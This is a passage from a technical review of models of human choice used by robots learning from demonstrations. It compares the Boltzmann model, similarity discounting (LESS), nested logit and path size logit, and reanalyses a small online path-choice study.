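Counting feature values evenly makes the result depend on how the designer defines the feature. In the example with 1,000 paths, suppose the designer uses the square of closeness as the feature. A closeness of 0.5 becomes 0.25, so the lower range covers a quarter of the possible values, and the LESS prediction for the indifferent person falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The Boltzmann prediction stays at 0.9 because the paths and their rewards have not changed.

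Even a change of units can change the predictions of a model that discounts similar trajectories. Suppose three right paths differ only in their distance from the table, in steps of three centimetres, and the left path differs greatly in some other feature. With σ fixed at 1, neighbouring right paths have a similarity of 0.9996 if the distance is in metres and 0.01 if it is in centimetres. If all four paths are equally good, switching from metres to centimetres lowers the left path's probability from 0.50 to 0.25. In the Boltzmann model, the same switch changes no predictions as long as the designer also divides the feature's weight by 100.

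Choosing a new bandwidth can undo a rescaling of all features by the same factor, but not a rescaling of one feature relative to the others. The usual precaution is to give every feature the same range or standard deviation. This makes the units irrelevant, but it also makes a full range of laptop distances count as much as a full range of table distances, which may not match how the person sees them. The scaling also depends on the sample, because one extreme trajectory can stretch a feature's range and make all the others look alike on that feature.

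Other uses of similarity in inverse reinforcement learning face the same difficulty. Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine expert demonstrations with other trajectories of unknown quality. They measure similarity with almost the same Gaussian function of feature distance, but they leave the Boltzmann model as it is. They choose θ to make the expert demonstrations likely, minus a penalty proportional to

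Σ s(ξ, ξ′) (θ·φ(ξ) − θ·φ(ξ′))²

where the sum runs over all pairs of trajectories. The penalty discourages a θ that gives very different rewards to similar trajectories. It does nothing to correct for crowding. In fact, a crowded region contributes more pairs and so has more influence on θ. Exact duplicates, which LESS discounts most, contribute nothing to the penalty, since equal features already guarantee equal rewards.

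Audiffren and colleagues' method outperformed the ordinary maximum-entropy method in a driving simulation and two grid worlds, which shows that feature distance can be informative about reward. This result is not evidence that people treat nearby trajectories as one option. The researchers call the choice of similarity function critical and report that task-specific functions usually work better than the Gaussian. They recommend a function that counts only trajectories close to each other as similar when designers know little about the task.

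### Choosing the bandwidth

A useful bandwidth for LESS is wider than the gaps within a group of near-duplicates and narrower than the gaps between groups. Suppose a single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2 for the three right paths and 10 for the left path, and all four paths are equally good. The table shows the probability of the left path at several bandwidths and two scores for choosing a bandwidth.

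| Bandwidth σ | Probability of left | Score as printed | Leave-one-out score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 5.5 | −3,344 |
| 1 | 0.38 | −1.8 | −36.1 |
| 3 | 0.47 | −4.9 | −9.4 |
| 5.2 | 0.38 | −6.3 | −8.3 |
| 10 | 0.29 | −7.9 | −9.3 |
| 100 | 0.25 | −16.6 | −17.7 |

Every density is 1 at a very small bandwidth, because each path is similar only to itself, and 4 at a very large bandwidth, because each path is similar to all four. Equal densities cancel, so both extremes give the Boltzmann model's 0.25. At a very small bandwidth, only trajectories with exactly equal features would still share a weight.

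Bobu, Scobee and colleagues choose the bandwidth automatically, with a rule that Bobu's thesis repeats unchanged:

σ* = arg max Σ log Σ s(φ(ξ), ξ′)

Both sums run over the sampled trajectories. For this purpose the similarity includes a constant factor of 1/(σ√2π), which gives a one-dimensional bell curve an area of one. The factor cancels out of the LESS probabilities, but it affects the choice of σ. The rule for choosing σ comes from kernel density estimation, which estimates a smooth distribution by placing a small bump on each data point and adding up the bumps. The rule picks the bump width that makes the sample most likely.

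The inner sum as printed includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which is 1/(σ√2π). This term grows without limit as the bandwidth σ shrinks, so the score is highest at a bandwidth of zero. The third column of the table shows the score rising as the bandwidth falls. Following the printed rule would turn LESS back into the Boltzmann model whenever the sampled trajectories all had different features. This problem is well known in statistics, and *Kernel Estimator and Bandwidth Selection for Density and its Derivatives* (2020), which describes a software package for such estimates, notes that this likelihood has a "trivial maximum" at zero.

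The standard fix is to leave each point out of its own sum, so that the score measures how well the other points predict it. *Kernel Density Estimation-Based Markov Models with Hidden State* (2018) says this prevents data points from "explaining themselves". In the example, the leave-one-out score peaks at a bandwidth of about 5.2, where LESS gives the left path 0.38. A bandwidth of 3 would have given it 0.47, much closer to the intended 0.5. The score is higher for wide bumps because the left path has no near neighbours, so only wide bumps on the paths on the right give it any real likelihood. The revised rule finds a bandwidth that describes the sample well, which need not be the distance at which people stop noticing differences between paths.

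Leaving out one point is not enough if every trajectory in the sample has an exact copy, because the copy takes the place of the missing point and the best bandwidth is again zero. Copies are plausible here, because an optimiser can find the same path for several different weight vectors. *A flexible method for estimating luminosity functions via Kernel Density Estimation* (2022) deals with repeated values in astronomical data by leaving out all the identical observations together. Leave-one-out likelihood can also fail for other reasons. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) finds that it picks far too small a bandwidth for checking whether a classifier's stated probabilities are accurate. That task differs from modelling movement, but both need a bandwidth for a purpose other than describing the data.

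The constant factor causes a separate problem because it is correct only for one feature. With three features it should be the cube of 1/(σ√2π), so the printed version penalises wide bumps too little. For example, suppose three features vary independently, each following a bell curve with the same standard deviation. With the correct constant, the best leave-one-out bandwidth shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, and the density estimate becomes more accurate. The printed constant instead makes the bandwidth settle at about 2.1 standard deviations in a large sample, so most of the sample looks similar. LESS would then give a trajectory two standard deviations from the centre only 1.4 times the weight of a central one with the same reward, whereas cancelling the true density would take a factor of 7.4.

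The printed rule could still have given a usable bandwidth if the computer search never tried very small values. In the same calculation, with 1,500 trajectories, the printed score also has a local peak at a bandwidth near 2.1 standard deviations, and it exceeds that peak only at bandwidths below about 1/400 of a standard deviation. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues report different results for LESS and the Boltzmann model, so they probably did not use a bandwidth of zero. They may have searched a limited range or left each point out of its own sum. The paper's project page, *Robot Models of Human Behavior* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), lists a talk and the paper but no code that would show which they did. This does not affect their study of human choices, where they set the densities by hand, at one for the left path and three for each path on the right.

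## The case for regrouping or restricting the options

A designer could keep the exponential weights and regroup or restrict the trajectories, rather than reweight the full list as LESS does. Someone moving a mug past a laptop probably does not compare thousands of trajectories. If the person first chooses which side of the laptop to pass, the Boltzmann formula may be right for that choice, and the mistake is applying it to single trajectories. Pitis defends the formula for independent actions but accepts that its main axiom fails when the actions have a hierarchical structure.

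### Choosing a side and then a path

Economists model such choices with the nested logit. The designer sorts the trajectories into groups and picks a number λ between 0 and 1, which should be lower the more alike the trajectories in a group are. With β already multiplied into the reward R, the combined value of group k is

I(k) = ln Σ exp(R(ξ) / λ)

where the sum runs over the trajectories in the group. The person chooses a group, and then a trajectory from it, with probabilities

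P(k) = exp(λ I(k)) / Σ exp(λ I(k′))

P(ξ | k) = exp(R(ξ) / λ) / exp(I(k))

When λ is 1, multiplying the two probabilities gives the Boltzmann model. For n equally good trajectories, λ I(k) is R + λ ln n, so the bonus for near-duplicates shrinks from ln n to λ ln n. In the economists' account of noisy choice, the hidden random terms within a group have a correlation of 1 − λ². This correlation is 0.75 when λ is 0.5, and when λ is near zero, the trajectories in a group have almost the same random term.

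The table shows the probability of a single left path when all paths are equally good and the right paths form one group.

| λ | Left, against 3 right paths | Left, against 30 right paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Boltzmann) | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Unless λ is zero, the right side's bonus still grows without limit as paths are added, whereas under LESS it levels off.

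Another of Pitis's axioms helps explain why grouping makes sense. It requires an action's probability to depend only on how much value the agent would lose if the action disappeared. In the Boltzmann model with one left path and three right paths, all four have the same probability, so losing any one of them reduces the agent's value by the same amount, 0.29 units of reward when β is 1. But losing one of the three right paths, which are near-copies, takes away almost nothing, whereas losing the only left path takes away a real alternative. In the nested logit with λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.64 for the left path and 0.02 for a right path.

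The nested logit has a drawback for modelling movement, because λ also controls how noisy the choice within a group is. With λ at 0.1, a path whose reward is 0.5 below the best in its group is 148 times less likely than the best one. It is only 1.6 times less likely in the Boltzmann model, and also in LESS if the two paths are equally crowded. A designer who lowers λ to remove the bonus therefore also predicts that people steer almost perfectly once they have picked a side. People's movements vary more than that, so a model of movement needs to set the noise in choosing a group separately from the noise in choosing a path within it.

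### Passing people on the left or the right

*Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* models how pedestrians avoid each other. The model assigns a probability to each combination of passing sides and uses a separate continuous distribution for the exact movements within each combination. Each combination covers everyone in the encounter, because one person's choice of side affects the others.

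Mathematicians call these combinations homotopy classes. Two trajectories belong to the same class if one can bend smoothly into the other without crossing an obstacle. To list the classes, Kretzschmar and colleagues build a Voronoi graph, a network of lines that run midway between neighbouring obstacles, and simplify it until each route through it represents exactly one class. They identify a class by its winding angles, which measure how far a trajectory turns around each obstacle and are the same for every trajectory in the class. Within each class, they sample trajectories with a method that follows the slope of the probability density towards likely movements. They fit the reward parameters as Ziebart and colleagues did, by matching average features. When people judged how human the trajectories looked, this model did better than the competing models.

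Kuderer (2015), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation*, applies the same idea to motorways, where the first choice is whether to change lanes, and to a robotic wheelchair. The wheelchair computes several paths that go round obstacles in different ways, the user picks one, and the wheelchair works out the details. For that user, each class of trajectories is a single option, so the number of trajectories in it does not affect the choice.

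Splitting the choice into two stages does not remove the bonus by itself. If the probability of passing on the right is proportional to the total Boltzmann weight of all trajectories on the right, multiplying the probabilities from the two stages gives the original model, and the wider side still gains. The designer therefore has to choose how to value each class. A simple choice is to value it by its best trajectory alone.

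Keeping only the best trajectory in each class is risky. In the earlier *Feature-Based Prediction of Trajectories for Socially Compliant Navigation*, Kuderer, Kretzschmar and colleagues also fitted a maximum-entropy model to pedestrians. Kretzschmar and colleagues report that this method estimated the average features from the peaks of the distribution alone, which underestimates the features and leads the model to favour very unlikely classes when people walk imperfectly. For example, suppose the best left path has a discomfort of 1 and the best right path has a discomfort of 3. Everyone goes left, but people wobble, so their average discomfort is 1.4. A model that contains only the two best paths can match this average only by sending 20% of people to the right, where nobody went. The imperfect trajectories in a class therefore have to stay in the model, as they do in LESS, even if their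 number should not determine how likely the class is.

Homotopy classes suit pedestrians better than robot arms. A person walking round a pillar must pass on one side or the other. A robot's hand can also pass over a laptop, so a path to the left of the laptop can be shifted over the top to the right without touching it. In three dimensions, the left and right paths therefore belong to the same class, and the designer would have to define the sides manually to separate them.

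Classes also have sharp boundaries. Two paths a few centimetres apart are in different classes if they pass a thin pole on opposite sides, while a path that brushes a wall can be in the same class as one that runs through the middle of a large room. Poles can also bring back the original problem. Suppose three thin poles in a row across the right side of a corridor divide it into four gaps. If each gap is one class, the left side is a single class, and all five classes are equally good, the left side gets a probability of 0.2. The designer could group the four gaps together, but would first have to decide that they are similar, which LESS determines with its bandwidth.

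### Plans and their executions

Another two-stage model gives a reason to let the ways of executing a plan affect the plan's probability. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, describe a robot that learns a household task from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, proposes short programs that might describe what the person was trying to do. A planner then works out how a person with each aim would probably behave, and the robot favours the programs that make the demonstrations look sensible.

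The person first chooses a plan outline π, such as "pick up the cup, then put it on the table". The person then chooses an execution τ, which fixes the grasp, the placement and the exact motion. Both choices follow a Boltzmann model. Each execution has a cost C(τ), and the planner draws sample executions of each outline. The score of an outline is its free energy, a term from physics:

F(π) = −(1/β₁) ln [average of exp(−β₁ C(τ)) over the sampled executions]

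The probability of an outline is then proportional to exp(−β₂ F(π)), where β₂ is the rationality coefficient for outlines. If β₁ is the coefficient for executions, this is a nested logit with λ equal to β₂/β₁, except that it averages over executions instead of summing over them. In the simulated tests, Zandonati and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 0.5, so λ was 0.5.

Because of the average, a plan becomes more probable when a larger share of its executions are good, regardless of how many executions it has. Suppose someone can carry a mug through a narrow gap or a wide one. One in ten executions through the narrow gap has a cost of 1, and the rest have a cost of 5 because the hand bumps into something. Every execution through the wide gap has a cost of 2. The table shows the probability of the narrow gap when both rationality coefficients are 1. For LESS, executions with the same cost are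 assumed to have the same features, and executions with different costs are assumed to have no similarity.

| Rule | 10 samples of each plan | 100 samples of the narrow plan, 10 of the wide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Boltzmann choice over all executions | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Free energy | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Cheapest execution of each plan | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| LESS | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In both free energy and LESS, drawing more samples of a plan should not make it more likely, but the two methods treat the ten original samples differently. LESS merges the nine bad executions into one unlikely option, so the narrow gap still looks attractive. Free energy counts those nine executions as evidence that the narrow plan usually goes wrong.

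Zandonati and colleagues justify the score partly by how planners behave. A planner that samples at random will sometimes find one good execution of an otherwise poor plan, and a score based on the best execution would overrate the plan because of that luck. Similarly, nobody controls their arm perfectly, so a sensible person may prefer a strategy that still works when their hand slips.

The free energy, which measures this preference exactly, equals the expected cost of the executions the person ends up with plus a penalty for steering away from what the planner would produce by chance. For the narrow gap, the expected cost is 1.57, because the person usually manages the good execution, and the penalty is 1.58. The total of 3.15 is well above the cost of 2 for the wide gap, which needs no steering.

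The share of executions that satisfy a constraint also matters when the robot infers constraints. Suppose only 5% of the sampled ways to bring a mug to the table keep it upright, and these have the same cost as the others. If the person only wanted the mug on the table, an upright demonstration would have a probability of 0.05. If the person also wanted it upright, the probability would be 1. One upright demonstration therefore favours the upright constraint by 20 to 1, and three favour it by 8,000 to 1. Zandonati and colleagues point out that a robot can detect such a constraint even though it hardly affects the cost, because demonstrations rarely satisfy it by chance.

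If LESS treated all upright executions as one option and all tilted executions as another, it would predict that someone who does not care about tilt keeps the mug upright half the time. Three demonstrations would then favour the constraint by only 8 to 1. Free energy seems better here if people who do not care about tilt often tilt the mug. But most people carry mugs upright out of habit, so 8,000 to 1 is probably far too confident. The 5% behind that ratio comes from how the planner samples grasps and motions, which does not reflect this habit.

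### What the experiments with plans measured

The first version of *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, from August 2025, scored each plan by its lowest-cost execution, the rule that agrees with LESS in the table above. Zandonati and colleagues tested it on 35 simulated tasks with coloured shapes, such as moving the smallest object to the centre. After three demonstrations of each of the 25 easier tasks, the inferred programs succeeded in 59% of new arrangements, compared with 22% for programs that the vision-language model proposed without scoring. On the ten harder tasks, the method identified the right task more than 3.5 times as often as the vision-language model alone.

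Zandonati and colleagues also asked 24 people to describe the tasks after watching the same videos, and excluded one who misunderstood the survey. The method identified the task more often with three demonstrations than people did with one. The researchers tested the later version, which uses free energy, on a real seven-jointed arm with new objects and layouts. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of planning with a vision-language model after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three.

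These are large gains for so few demonstrations, and they make a good case for using a planner to judge what a person was trying to do. They are little evidence about which plan score is right, because the baselines did not score plans. Success also depends on finding the right task, which a robot can do even if it misjudges how often people choose each plan.

The execution model also allows for less clumsiness than the argument for free energy suggests. To save computing time, it gives zero probability to a demonstration that never reaches the supposed goal. The robot can therefore conclude that someone was aiming for a coaster if they drop a mug in the wrong place and then move it to the coaster, but not if they hold the mug over the coaster and put it down elsewhere.

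### Crowding and ease of execution

Someone who accepts the argument about clumsy hands can still reject the Boltzmann bonus, because crowding in feature space need not measure how easy a movement is. Ease depends on the neighbouring movements that a small slip of the hand would produce, and these may differ greatly in their features. In a wide gap beside a laptop, for example, paths at different distances from the laptop have different feature values, so they can be uncrowded in feature space even though the gap is easy to get through.

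Crowded regions can also contain difficult movements. Two mirror-image paths on opposite sides of the laptop may have identical features, but a slip while following one never produces the other. If a designer chooses a smaller sphere around the laptop, more paths crowd together at a laptop feature of zero, but none of them becomes easier for the person.

The designer could instead put ease into the reward, as a feature that measures the expected cost when the hand wobbles. LESS could use this feature as well. If someone who aims for the narrow gap has no control over which of the ten executions results, the expected cost is 4.6. A model that compares this with the wide gap's cost of 2 gives the narrow gap a probability of only 7%. Free energy gives 24% because it assumes that the person has enough control to avoid most of the bad executions. Which figure is closer depends on the person's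 skill, which a robot could estimate from how much their movements vary when their aim is known.

### Demonstrators who cannot do everything

A person's skill also limits which trajectories belong in the choice set. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) objected to the usual assumption that a person could have demonstrated any movement the robot can make. Many people who use assistive arms steer them with a joystick and cannot coordinate all the joints. If such a person wants to keep a cup of coffee upright but always spills some, a robot that makes the usual assumption may conclude that the person wanted to spill it.

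For example, suppose the person can't spill less than 75% of the coffee and demonstrates a 75% spill. The robot considers two rewards, one that falls by 4 as the spill goes from nothing to the whole cup, and one that rises by 4. It starts with equal belief in both, and β is 1. If its choice set contains spills of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, the robot assigns only a 12% probability to the person having wanted the cup upright. If the choice set contains only the spills of 75% and 100%, the probability is 73%.

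Since a robot will never know the person's choice set exactly, Jonnavittula and Losey asked whether it is safer for the robot to assume a set that is too large or too small. Their analysis assumes that the person always picks the best available trajectory. If the robot's set is too small but contains the demonstration, the demonstration is still the best choice in it under the person's true reward, so the robot never rules that reward out. At worst, the set contains only the demonstration and the robot learns nothing. If the set is too large, it may contain a better trajectory that the person could not produce, and the robot can then become certain of a wrong reward.

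This guarantee holds only if the person chooses perfectly. Suppose a skilled person who could spill any amount wants to empty the cup but stops a little early, at 75%. A robot that considers only spills of 75% and 100% will again assign a 73% probability to the person wanting the cup upright. A small choice set is therefore safer for people with limited control than for people who can do anything but sometimes choose carelessly.

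The robot could try to learn the choice set by waiting for the person to demonstrate everything they can do, but people mostly show their better movements. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can only tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. They therefore generate alternatives from the demonstrations themselves, in three ways:

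- Add small random deformations to the path, as if the person had nudged the joystick by mistake.
- Find a similar path that needs less joystick input.
- Find a similar path on which the joystick input changes as little as possible.

The robot then applies the ordinary Boltzmann model to the demonstrations and these alternatives. If the alternatives spill more coffee than the person did, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

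Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated users with limits such as slow reactions or a short range of vision. The tasks included balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and steering three cars one at a time. Compared with a robot given the true choice set, robots that treated users as having unlimited ability were more confident and robots with restricted sets were less confident, as the analysis predicted.

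They then asked ten students to steer a seven-jointed arm with a two-axis joystick. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks: dropping rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stacking a marker, and carrying coffee upright. The researchers made each task hard to demonstrate well. In the bin task, students could control the hand's position but not its rotation. In the marker task, they had to work with noise added to the arm's motion, and in the coffee task, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup.

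The full method estimated the intended reward parameters more accurately than a method that assumed unlimited ability, and it produced movements closer to the best possible ones. It also did better than a version that used only random deformations, so including the simpler alternatives helped. The students also rated it higher. The study had only ten participants, and the researchers made sure that none of them could demonstrate the intended behaviour, so it does not show how the method treats a person whose demonstrations are already what they want. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that designers may have to tune how the alternatives are generated for each environment.

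Restricting the choice set removes the thousands of distant detours that inflate the normaliser, but it can create new near-duplicates, because a random deformation of a demonstration is almost identical to it. Suppose the choice set in the coffee example contains the demonstration, ten deformations that also spill about 75%, and the one alternative that spills everything. The eleven near-copies dominate the normaliser under both rewards, and the probability that the person wanted the cup upright falls from 73% to 55%. LESS would count the eleven as one option and restore the 73%. A robot that restricts its choice set may therefore still need to discount the similar trajectories in it.

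## What people choose when similar paths are added

Discounting similar trajectories makes sense only if people do not treat every near-copy of a path as a full extra option. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues tested this in an online study. One group chose between a left path and a right path, and another chose between a left path and three similar right paths. If people count each near-copy in full, the two extra paths should draw many of them away from the left.

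### The grid study

The researchers recruited 80 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw a grid of squares with one obstacle in the middle and several paths drawn from a start to a goal. The task was to choose a short path that avoided the obstacle.

The control group saw a left path and a right path that were mirror images, with the same length and colour. The test group saw these two paths and two more on the right, which matched the first right path in length, colour and number of turns. Both groups also saw a longer path that ran straight through the obstacle, which the researchers used to identify people who had ignored the instructions. They excluded three such people, leaving 40 in the control group and 37 in the test group.

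To predict the test group's choices, both models need to know how much people like each path. Even mirror-image paths may not be equally attractive, since people might have a habit of going one way. The researchers therefore used the control group to measure the relative appeal of the two sides. In that group, 47.5% chose left and 52.5% chose right, so

exp R(left) / exp R(right) = 0.475 / 0.525 = 0.905

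This ratio replaces the unknown reward. Assume that all three right paths are equally good, and give each an exponentiated reward of 1. The left path then has 0.905, and the Boltzmann model predicts that the test group will choose left with probability

0.905 / (0.905 + 3) = 0.23

For LESS, the researchers set the density of the left path to 1 and that of each right path to 3. Each right path then has a weight of 1/3, and the prediction is

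0.905 / (0.905 + 3 × 1/3) = 0.475

With these densities, LESS predicts that the extra paths will not change the share of people who go left. A nested logit with λ near zero predicts the same, as does a model in which people first choose a side of the obstacle and value each side by its best path. The study can therefore test whether near-copies count in full, but not whether LESS discounts them better than other methods do.

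### The published results

In the test group, 41% chose left, which is much closer to the LESS prediction than to the Boltzmann prediction. The researchers compared the models once on left against right and once on all four paths separately.

| Measure | Boltzmann | LESS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted share choosing left | 23% | 47.5% |
| Chi-square, left against right | 6.27 (p < 0.05) | 0.72 (p = 0.4) |
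| Chi-square, four paths | 9.72 (p < 0.05) | 5.76 (p = 0.12) |
| Equivalence bound, left against right | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Equivalence bound, four paths | 0.36 | 0.29 |

In the chi-square test, the observed counts differed significantly from the Boltzmann model's predictions but not from LESS's. With only 37 people, however, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which can show that the true probabilities lie within a chosen distance of a prediction. They had not decided what distance would count as negligible, so they reported the smallest distance at which the test would succeed.

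For two options, this distance is √2 times the difference in the probability of going left. The bounds of 0.22 and 0.39 therefore mean that the true share is probably within 16 percentage points of the LESS prediction and within 28 points of the Boltzmann prediction. LESS does better, but 16 points is a wide margin. When the researchers compared all four paths, the two bounds were much closer together.

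The four-path comparison is less favourable to LESS because people chose one of the three right-hand paths more often than either of the others, whereas both models predicted equal shares. The published chi-square values imply that 11 or 12 of the 22 people who went right chose this path. It has more squares in the grid's rightmost column than any other path, and the researchers suggest that people may have cared about something the models left out, such as distance from the obstacle. The difference may also be due to chance, since choices at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the three paths were equally attractive.

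### Allowing for error in the control group

The published percentages correspond to 19 of 40 people in the control group and 15 of 37 in the test group, and these counts reproduce the published chi-square values for left versus right. The rest of the reanalysis uses these counts and is not part of the published study.

The published test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people. If two more of them had chosen left, the Boltzmann prediction would have been 27% instead of 23%, and the test group's choices would no longer have differed significantly from it (p = 0.06).

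A fairer test treats both groups as samples. It is simplest to work with log odds, the natural logarithm of the number who went left divided by the number who went right. The log odds were ln(19/21) = −0.10 in the control group and ln(15/22) = −0.38 in the test group, a fall of 0.28. The Boltzmann model predicts a fall of ln 3, or 1.10, because there are three times as many right paths. LESS predicts no fall. The standard error of the observed fall is

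√(1/19 + 1/21 + 1/15 + 1/22) = 0.46

The observed fall is therefore 1.77 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction (p ≈ 0.08) and 0.61 from the LESS prediction (p ≈ 0.54). The difference from the Boltzmann prediction is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The results still favour LESS, but by a smaller margin. If the control ratio were exact, the test group's choices would be about 11 times as probable under LESS as under the Boltzmann model. If each model instead uses the ratio that best fits both groups, the two groups' choices are about 4 times as probable under LESS.

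The observed share also fits a partial discount. If each pair of right paths has a similarity of s, each right path has a density of 1 + 2s, and a left share of 41% corresponds to an s of about 0.63. But the 95% confidence interval includes every similarity from 0 to 1, so the study provides almost no evidence about how large the discount should be.

Luce's rule could be tested more directly, without assuming that all the right paths are equally good. The rule requires the odds between the left path and the original right path to stay the same, however good the added paths are. The totals for left and right don't show these odds, because they combine the original right path with the added ones. If the original was the favourite right path, the odds changed little between the groups, and the difference could easily be chance (p of about 0.4 to 0.5). If an added path was the favourite, the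 original lost far more support than the left path did, and the evidence against Luce's rule could be as strong as p ≈ 0.01.

### Differences between people

The calculation with the control ratio also assumes that everyone has the same reward. Each person made only one choice, so a 47.5% share could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that about half strongly prefer left and the rest strongly prefer right. Even if everyone follows the Boltzmann model, these two cases lead to very different predictions when more right paths are added.

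Suppose part of the group values the left side more by d, the rest value the right side more by the same amount, and their proportions produce the 47.5% seen in the control group. The table shows what happens after two equally good right paths appear.

| Strength of preference d | Chance of taking the preferred side in the control group | Boltzmann prediction for left in the test group |
| --- | --- | --- |
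| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 36% |
| 3 | 95% | 42% |

People with a strong preference for the left keep going left, no matter how many right paths are available. With a preference of 3, the Boltzmann model predicts almost exactly the 41% the researchers observed, without any discount for similarity. Preferences that strong seem unlikely for two mirror-image paths on a screen, but weaker ones would still bring the Boltzmann prediction closer to 41%.

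Transport researchers face the same ambiguity. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) distinguish two sources of correlation, shared roads and lasting differences between travellers, and recommend that modellers state which one they mean. A robot that learns one person's preferences needs to know how that person responds to nearly identical paths, and the share of a group that chooses each path may not show this.

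Asking each person to choose many times would help, but habits would then complicate the results. *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (2023) describes experiments in which people chose among two or three routes day after day. With three routes, the model that best predicted when people switched included a preference for each route and a separate tendency to stay on it.

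### How far the result reaches

The grid study gives moderate evidence that fewer people choose near-copies of a path than the Boltzmann model predicts when everyone has the same reward. The study used only one layout, with one obstacle. People picked from a few drawings, whereas someone guiding a robot arm has to produce a movement and may never think of most of the alternatives. Drawing three paths close together may also encourage people to see them as a group.

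The study also did not test the part of LESS that measures similarity, because the researchers set the densities by hand.

Three years later, Bobu's thesis reports the same study without new participants. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the LESS experiments in their survey as showing that LESS describes human feedback better than the Boltzmann model does. The only evidence for that conclusion from choices people made with and without near-copies comes from these 77 people. No later experiment appears to have added near-duplicate paths and measured the effect.

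An experiment on paths might be able to estimate the size of the discount by adapting a method from research on another kind of choice. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) studies choices of which of four items is most similar to a target item. If Luce's independence holds, each item has a fixed score for its similarity to the target, whatever the other items are. The method lets the scores vary with the set of items and estimates how much they vary, which shows how badly the rule fails and not just whether it fails.

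### Discounting routes that share roads

Transport researchers have much more data on real journeys, but they rarely observe what happens when someone adds a route. Their most common correction, path size logit, adds κ times the logarithm of a route's path size to its reward. Path size is 1 for a route that shares no road with the others, and a link shared by n routes counts for 1/n of its length.

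The coefficient κ sets the strength of the discount. When κ is 0, the model is the ordinary logit, or Boltzmann, model. When κ is 1, identical routes together get the weight of one route. Between 0 and 1, n identical routes together keep a bonus of (1 − κ) ln n. The theory behind the correction implies κ = 1 if the hidden random terms have their usual scale, and *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* fixes κ at 1 instead of estimating it from the trips.

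*Route Choice Models with Subpath Components* (Bierlaire and Frejinger, 2005) illustrates path size with a small network. Taking the lengths as kilometres, route 1 is 10 km long and shares no links with the other routes. Route 2 is 10 km long, route 3 is 12 km long, and they share a 6 km link. Route 2 has 4 km of its own, so its path size is 4/10 + (6/10 × 1/2) = 0.70. Route 3 has 6 km of its own, so its path size is 6/12 + (6/12 × 1/2) = 0.75. The table shows the probability of each route if a traveller finds all three equally good apart from the overlap.

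| Route | Path size | κ = 0 | κ = 0.16 | κ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The middle value, 0.16, is an estimate from real car journeys, and it makes almost no difference to the probabilities.

### Car journeys in Borlänge

The estimate comes from *Capturing Correlation in Route Choice Models using Subnetworks* (Frejinger and Bierlaire, 2006), which used GPS records from the Swedish town of Borlänge. Nearly 200 vehicles there had carried GPS devices for a traffic safety study, and the analysis covered 1,693 trips by 24 of them. Besides path size, the model included travel time, left turns and whether a route used a major junction.

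The estimated κ was 0.16, with a standard error of 0.07. Overlap therefore reduced a route's appeal, but by far less than the theoretical value of 1 implies. With a κ of 0.16, a traveller choosing between one left route and three identical right routes would go left with probability 0.28, compared with 0.25 under the ordinary logit and 0.50 under a full discount.

Even this estimate may be too high. To build the choice sets, the researchers found the fastest route for each trip, then the fastest route without each of its links in turn. For a fifth of the pairs of start and end points, this procedure found none of the routes that drivers had taken, many of which were long detours around the town centre. The researchers added those routes afterwards. The chosen routes therefore overlapped less with the alternatives partly because the procedure had missed them, which could exaggerate drivers'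 preference for distinct routes.

Frejinger and Bierlaire also tried treating routes as similar if they used the same main road through the town, even if they used different stretches of it. Such routes could share part of their hidden random term. This model fitted the trips much better than path size logit, and adding these shared terms reduced the estimated κ to about zero. They then fitted the models to the trips between 80% of the pairs of start and end points and predicted the trips between the other pairs, using five random splits. Path size logit predicted about as well as the ordinary logit, and the models with main roads predicted better.

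These results support the general view that similar options compete with each other more than the Boltzmann model allows. They also suggest that drivers group routes by recognisable roads, such as the national road through the centre, more than by the exact distance the routes share.

If the three right paths in the grid study were exact duplicates, the 41% share would correspond to a κ of 0.74, with a standard error of 0.42. This is compatible with both the full discount and the much smaller one implied by the Borlänge coefficient. Route data can give far more precise estimates. In simulations in *A bounded path size route choice model excluding unrealistic routes*, 1,500 artificial trips were enough to recover κ with a standard error of about 0.10 to 0.16, when the simulated travellers followed the model and the researchers knew their choice sets.

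### When overlap makes a route more attractive

Travellers can also prefer routes that overlap. Bierlaire and Frejinger had earlier analysed 1,461 trips by a single Borlänge vehicle and found a path size coefficient of −1.90, with a standard error of 0.12. They applied the coefficient to path size itself, not its logarithm, so it is not directly comparable with κ. Its negative sign means that the driver favoured routes that shared roads with other routes. A route with a path size of 0.5 had about 2.6 times the weight of an otherwise equal route with a path size of 1.

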